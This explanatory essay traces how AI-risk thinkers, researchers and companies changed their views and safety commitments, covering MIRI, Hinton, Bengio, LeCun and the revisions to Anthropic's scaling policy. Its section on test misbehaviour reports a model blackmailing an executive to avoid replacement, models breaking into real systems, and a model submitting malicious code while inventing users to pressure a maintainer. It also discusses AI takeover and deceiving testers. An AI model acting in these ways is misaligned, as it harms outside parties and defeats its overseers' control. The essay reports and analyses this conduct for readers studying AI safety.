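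Eventually the institute's leaders came close to Dai's view. A footnote in its 2024 strategy says Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter people.

### From building a safe one to stopping everyone

The institute changed its strategy in 2023 for two reasons. It had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because its own research had been disappointing and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It was also more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The institute thought public statements by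 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had done much to make worries about AI respectable.

The institute now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from reckless users. If governments won't agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. The institute thought these efforts were very unlikely to work, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. It also said that never building a superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, so it has not given up the singularitarians' original hope.

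This second shift had more evidence behind it than the first. In 2002 Yudkowsky had only an argument, whereas by 2023 the institute had seen 20 years of alignment research and some surprisingly capable AI. But the institute's own failures are weak evidence that nobody could solve the problem. One reader of the 2024 strategy estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at the institute, also dissented. She thought that it was best at research, and that sound technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

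The institute could afford the change. In December 2024, it reported that it had just over two years of reserves and had put off a formal fundraiser (MIRI, 2024).

### The 2025 book and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* makes a similar case and says that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

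*The Problem* goes well beyond what Yudkowsky concluded in 2002. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting it automatically until it behaves as they want, rather than writing goals into it, and the institute expects this to produce goals that only resemble the intended ones. The paper's main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was useful until people invented junk food. An AI's goals might likewise look fine in training but diverge from what its developers wanted once it was powerful enough to have new options. By then it would have reason to resist correction, because changing its goals would stop it from achieving them, and developers might get no second attempt.

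The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book relied too much on the comparison with evolution. Developers can test an AI in many situations and keep training it when it misbehaves, which evolution never did for humans. He also thought the book assumed a sudden jump in ability, and that a slower rise would give people time to learn from weaker systems and use them to help with safety. Goertzel had made much the same point about sudden jumps 15 years earlier. The institute answers that weaker systems may not show the most dangerous problems, and that an AI clever enough to deceive its testers could pass their tests.

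These criticisms weaken the case for near-certain doom more than the case for caution. A government might reasonably want to halt a technology with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. But the lower the risk, the more it matters what people would lose by waiting, as Goertzel had argued.

In November 2025 the institute's researchers published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and track advanced chips. Governments had adopted nothing like it by December 2026. The heads of the largest AI laboratories have endorsed slowing down, but by much less than the institute wants.

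### Did the warnings help start the race?

Critics have pointed out that the people who warned about superintelligence also helped create the companies now trying to build it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to found OpenAI.

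Good evidence supports some of these connections. The investor Peter Thiel began supporting the institute in the winter of 2005–06. DeepMind's founders met him through the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and he became one of their first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped match donations to the institute that winter and later invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The institute had also helped fund OpenCog directly, six years after Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to write code.

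It's much harder to show that the warnings made AI arrive sooner. Computers were getting faster, and from about 2012 the success of neural networks gave large companies a strong commercial reason to invest, whatever anyone said about extinction. Legg already wanted to build human-level AI, and Amodei was questioning the institute's ideas years before he helped found a company. The warnings may have had more effect on who built advanced AI, and how much those people worried about it, than on when it arrived. They also drew people into alignment research. Without the warnings, the same companies might have started later but with less interest in safety.

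The claim is strongest when applied to the institute's old belief that somebody careful had to build a superintelligence first. Anyone who accepted that belief and trusted their own judgement had a reason to start a company. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic used similar reasoning, and they had far more money than the institute ever did.

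## What changed the minds of machine learning researchers after 2022?

At first the singularitarians' warnings had little effect on the people getting neural networks to work. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between many simple units. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that systems descended from that work might escape human control, but LeCun disagreed.

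Two open letters show when opinion changed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused. Bengio signed the letter, but Hinton did not. Bengio had changed his mind quickly. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak quotes him as saying in April that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. In May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

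### Hinton on digital and biological learning

For 50 years Hinton assumed that making computers more like brains would make them better. In early 2023, while working at Google, he was trying to work out how analogue computers could run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he says this work convinced him that digital computers have something a brain can never have.

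*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) compares how analogue and digital machines share what they learn. An analogue machine can save power by using the peculiarities of its own circuits, but what it learns then works only on that machine. That knowledge is lost when the machine stops working unless another machine has learned to imitate its outputs, which is slow. People teach each other in much the same way. A digital model is a set of numbers that behaves identically on any suitable hardware, so thousands of copies can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. Each copy thereby benefits from the data used to train all the others.

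Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second, while Hinton says that digital copies can share trillions of bits. At Bengio's rate, a person would need about 800 years to speak one trillion bits. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one good sentence can save a listener a lot of trial and error, while a network may need many examples to learn the same thing. But the gap helps explain how GPT-4 could know so much more than any one person with far fewer connections than a brain.

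Engineers had trained copies of a network in parallel for about a decade, but the technique took on new significance for Hinton once he saw what it could produce. His argument concerns only what AI would be able to do. He wrote in 2023 that *if* a digital superintelligence ever wanted control, people probably could not stop it, and he called making sure that it never wanted control the most urgent research question in AI.

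Hinton shortened his forecast at the same time. In a May 2023 newspaper interview, reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, he said he used to think smarter-than-human AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That month his new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he held it without much confidence. His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images by 2021, and in 2024 he admitted that it would take another five to ten years. In mid-2026, according to Fortune (2026), he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. That forecast already looked slow by November, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

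Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had resigned from Google specifically to share his concerns, but in an oral history recorded by the University of Edinburgh (2024), he says that he left because he was old and used the opportunity to warn people. He concentrated on the threat to human existence because many people were calling it science fiction and insisting that language models understood nothing.

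Hinton had heard about the dangers long before. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". By 2023 he had stopped saying that. He now applied the race argument to his past work, saying he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

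### What Bengio had set aside

Bengio gives a fuller account of his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a superhuman AI whose aims differ from people's could be disastrous. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but carried on as before, because he thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for a kind of system that did not yet exist.

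When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. He had argued that neural networks lacked an ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on a method to supply it. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, probably without any basic change in design. If scale alone could close much of the gap, and his method the rest, human-level AI could be near. In August 2023 he estimated with 90 per cent confidence that it was 5 to 20 years away.

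Bengio also worried that someone with modest skills could cheaply retrain a harmless-looking model for malicious purposes, or turn a chatbot into an agent that acted on the internet. He read more about AI safety only after his concern had begun to grow, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. That lecture strengthened a shift that was already under way, since CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) dates it to 25 May, two months after the pause letter.

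Professional pride made the shift harder. Bengio writes that most researchers want to see themselves as contributing something good, and that suspecting they have contributed to something destructive is painful, so they reach for reassuring arguments. He was also thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild. TIME reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

These feelings could bias a researcher either way. Pride may lead people to dismiss a danger, but believing that their work could end the world also makes that work seem very important. Bengio admits that his own thinking is probably biased too. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like somebody to convince him that there is no need to worry. He has since changed what he works on, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that answers questions without pursuing goals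 of its own.

### Old arguments with a nearer date

ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided new evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but much less about what goals it would have. On that question, Bengio relied on arguments he had read in 2019, which others had made years earlier. He still had good reason to reconsider them once his forecast shortened, since he had set them aside mainly because he thought powerful AI was far off.

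People who had accepted the arguments early used the same evidence differently. Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002, when there was no capable system to look at. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, was working on alignment well before ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's current picture is very close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Progress in AI has mostly changed when Christiano expects things to happen. He was still fairly relaxed about the timing in *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 interview with Patel.

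| | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | New evidence he cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Smarter-than-human AI in 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years (2023) | What digital copies can share; five years of rapid progress |
| Bengio | Human-level AI in decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years (2023) | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Christiano | Very powerful AI: 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown (2026) | Hundreds of mathematical results; faster progress |

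The early believers trusted an argument that nobody could test and might have spent their careers on an imaginary problem, while those who waited for evidence had less time left to act on it. Bengio illustrates the choice with Szilard and Fermi's disagreement in 1939 over what counted as caution. He concludes that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers may need to take precautions before the evidence is in.

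### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys suggest that the field moved less than Hinton and Bengio did. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. About 70 per cent disagreed that research aimed at such intelligence should halt until people could fully control it.

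Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested whether experts who know the safety arguments are more concerned. Of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may read more about safety. Bengio's history partly supports both explanations, since he knew Russell's argument for years before acting on it and then read much more once he was alarmed.

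The largest of these surveys, by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, allows a rough comparison of opinion before and after ChatGPT. They questioned 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. In 2022, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, they gave the same odds for 2047. But the median probability they assigned to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 per cent both times.

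ChatGPT seems to have shortened researchers' forecasts without making the typical researcher more pessimistic about the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 survey drew on more venues and only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. The answers also depended on the wording. Other respondents, asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although loss of control is only one way either could happen. People who answer like this probably don't have a precise number in mind. Even so, between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

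### LeCun's dissent

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he denies that language models are close to doing so or that intelligence would make a machine want power.

His technical argument starts from an estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about as much information through the eyes as the largest language models get from all their text. Text describes the physical world in little detail, so he thinks that models trained on it cannot reliably predict the effects of their actions, and therefore cannot plan well. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He had recently left Meta to found a company that builds the alternative he favours: systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. This gives him a financial interest in being right, though he held the view long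 before founding the company.

LeCun's argument about motives does not depend on how capable AI becomes. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals the drive to survive and dominate because it helped them reproduce, and that engineers have no reason to give machines the same drive. In August 2025 LeCun said that designers should build AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within hard-wired guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy. He expects engineers to make such systems safe by improving them gradually, as they did with jet engines, which nobody proved safe before building them.

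LeCun thinks restraint also has dangers. In November 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. If he is right, heeding the warnings would probably leave a few companies in control of a technology everyone depends on.

Hinton says the main difference between him and LeCun is that he thinks AI is already intelligent, while LeCun thinks cats are more intelligent. The mathematical results of 2026 make LeCun's view much harder to defend, though a defender could answer that mathematics is unusually easy to check and that AI remains clumsy in the physical world. LeCun's argument about motives has held up better, but an AI with no urge to dominate might still resist correction or deceive people because doing so helps it finish a task. LeCun's guardrails are meant to prevent this, but the leading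 companies are building a different kind of system.

Some critics object to the focus on future dangers. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes the journalist Alex Reisner hearing Bengio warn about future AIs deceiving their creators without mentioning the fake videos that already affect public debate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has made a similar complaint about researchers in general. They may be right about where attention goes, but that is no reason to think the larger danger is unreal.

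### Models that misbehaved in tests

In 2023 the fear that an AI would pursue its aims in unacceptable ways rested mostly on inference. Since then researchers have watched models do it. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials, and other companies' models often did the same. Hinton (2025), in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, cites this as proof that AI has already used blackmail to avoid replacement, but he doesn't mention that the scenario was invented and gave the models few other options.

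The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they involved real targets. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

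A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in July did involve deception. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented other users to put pressure on the project's maintainer. To check whether the model had done this only because it thought it was in an exercise, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often, although it frequently said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

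These cases weaken the claim that an AI would need a drive for power to do harm, since the models were only trying to complete their assignments. But the cases are still far from a takeover. The testers had asked for attacks of some kind, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often remarked that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations they believed were real.

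### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have asked for more since the 2023 call for a six-month pause. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Russell, who also signed, said that this was not really a ban and only asked for adequate safety measures. Whether it amounts to a ban depends on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions, and the statement did not specify who would judge. A year later Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). That month he also told the BBC that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction within ten years, according to *Čuveni nobelovac*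 (Benčić, 2026).

In November 2026 Hinton introduced Christiano at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’*, written for Forbes Australia, that Hinton told the audience he and his peers had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He compared supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Both men warned that training on human ratings rewards an AI for getting high scores, which is different from making it want to help.

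Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He reasoned that AI is doing more of the work of improving AI, which could speed up progress until nobody can control the result. These are personal judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

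Less alarmed researchers no longer dismiss the possibility that AI will soon surpass human experts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid, self-reinforcing improvement, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil does not expect full automation of work until around 2040. They agree that society needs a serious plan in either case.

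Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take 6 to 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, he argues, if a laboratory later slowed down for safety, a thief could use its methods to race ahead. He therefore treats the risk of a race as a reason to pause early, while stolen work would still be less dangerous. Christiano had recently joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, though he said he was speaking only for himself. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

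## Have AI companies kept their promises of restraint?

The heads of the leading AI companies have warned for years that their technology could be disastrous. They have also promised in writing to hold back in certain circumstances, so outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies did.

### Why build something you fear?

Shane Legg argued in 2008 that a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. DeepMind had few rivals then. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has said he imagined pausing to study the systems closely once they became powerful enough to be dangerous, a plan that depended on DeepMind being well ahead.

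Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which worried Sam Altman. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology, though personal conflicts also played a part. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have developers who care about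 safety at the frontier.

All three companies therefore rely on some version of the race argument, but they helped to make it true. OpenAI's founders were responding to Google, and Anthropic's to OpenAI. Each company can now point to the other two as proof that AI is coming regardless. The argument also provides no stopping point, because it justifies carrying on at any level of danger as long as some rival looks worse. The founders judge for themselves which rivals are worse, and they have a great deal of money and standing at stake. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over this kind of reasoning, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

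One of the companies' two replies is that safety research requires the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that working with them had consistently proved essential for finding ways to make AI safer. This is plausible, since a weak model may not show the behaviour that researchers need to study. But it justifies having access to a strong model, not selling one or training the next.

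The other reply is that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safeguards. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring the largest developers to publish such policies. A campaign group without a leading model might not have had this influence. Whether the influence makes up for adding another competitor depends on how much the safeguards restrain developers.

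### OpenAI's charter and its alignment team

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Its leaders worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

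OpenAI has never publicly invoked its charter's clause on helping a rival. The trigger looked remote in 2018, but no longer does if forecasts like Christiano's are right. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to help, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so the company could decline to help any of its rivals without breaking its promise.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that was easier to check. It said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to then to a new "superalignment" team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, was meant to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI was acquiring computing power quickly, so the promised amount would have been a falling share of its total even if the team had received all of it.

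Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised fifth and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. That could in principle be just as good for safety, but without a separate team whose share could be measured, nobody could check whether OpenAI kept the promise. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024, according to ArcaMax.

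### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its promise under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, and in June it published principles that ruled out, among other things, building weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It said at the same time that it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

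Google's AI principles did sometimes limit the work it pursued. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that Google would not use DeepMind's technology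 for military purposes.

Hassabis and Manyika justified the change by arguing that the world had become more competitive, without claiming that AI weapons had become less dangerous. Someone who thinks democracies need good weapons could still reasonably see the old pledge as a mistake. Some physicists made a similar change when they returned to Los Alamos after the Korean War began.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

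Anthropic went further than either company in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts AI models into "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Models at the second level, where Anthropic placed its own at the time, show early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reaches the third level if it could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people.

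Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with them. It acknowledged that compliance might require research breakthroughs and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

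To decide when to pause training, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. The tests were supposed to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests should raise the alarm at 100. A model that passed a test at 99 units would be tested again at 396 and would set off the alarm before it reached 600. Anthropic would then stop training until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already reached the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock it down and consider deleting it.

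A year later Anthropic reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. The company judged that the lapses had created little risk. The delay was trivial, but the missing margin was more serious because the whole scheme relied on it. Anthropic also conceded that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence.

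In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards for the first time. They included programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company could not rule out that its new model needed these safeguards, so it applied them without waiting for proof. This is the best example of the policy working as intended, although the company says the costs were reasonable. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

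### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic addressed the race argument in a footnote to its 2023 policy, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its rules after consulting governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

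Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024. It added a footnote saying that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or release catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, although the exception had made that commitment conditional.

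Other companies did much the same. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its planned safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

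Each of these clauses is sensible on its own, because a company does the world little good by withholding something that anyone can get elsewhere. But when every company has one, a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, especially the duty to announce the change, since a company that must explain itself publicly may hesitate, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions.

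### The February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold at which AI could fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that set the threshold.

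Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards are now mostly recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay in only two situations:

- It is about to have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
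- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has its risks under control, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

The first rule commits the company to using a lead to improve safety, and the second stops it from being the least careful company when the rest of the industry is careful. Neither covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are about equally advanced and nobody is sure how safe the others are. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had covered that situation too.

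The company gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had found danger thresholds much harder to measure than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower, better studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

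It is hard to measure whether a model is dangerous, but that is a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, since uncertainty gives a cautious company more reason to wait. Anthropic, however, cited this difficulty to explain why it could not persuade other companies and governments to act. The third reason is stronger, because promising to stop until an impossible safeguard exists means promising to stop indefinitely. The company argued that this could make the world less safe by letting the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. But it had foreseen in 2023 that it might need breakthroughs, and it had promised to pause anyway.

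Anthropic also admitted that no careful developer had yet stopped while careless ones went ahead, but said this looked likely and it was preparing for it. It gave up the commitment before learning the consequences of keeping it. A defender could say this was more honest than waiting for the crisis, or than defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy. The company says it considered and rejected the second option. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company, in comments to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

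Critics focused on how the change affected the value of such promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Whether it broke them depends partly on what counts as breaking them. The 2023 policy allowed the board to change it, and Anthropic published the new version. But people who joined or supported the company because of its promise to pause had reason to expect that promise to survive competition, since the original footnote had said it would.

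Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as everyday chatbot errors. She says the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

Anthropic has since strengthened some parts of the policy. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to demand outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. In the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. Nobody could ever show that the company had broken this promise, though it may be sincere.

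### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while weakening its pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

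In *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers accuse Anthropic of, among other things, presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The second charge is accurate, though the statement's word "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. Its lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to narrow a safety bill, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed the law that California eventually passed.

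The list of signatories is impressive but hard to interpret. It includes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself; the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and a co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. People who think AI is about to kill everyone and people who think such fears are nonsense can both object to a company that claims special trust. We can learn something about that claim from their agreement, but little about how dangerous Anthropic's models are compared with anyone else's. The statement's introduction also accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing.

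An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan, in an article published ten days later, that the company had tried to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remained true to its vision. This does not address the point about self-improving AI. Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, but they still valued the company at about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day of trading.

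The criticism from former allies is probably harder for Anthropic to dismiss. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Those researchers may hold this view partly because they think Anthropic is winning.

### What the companies kept or added

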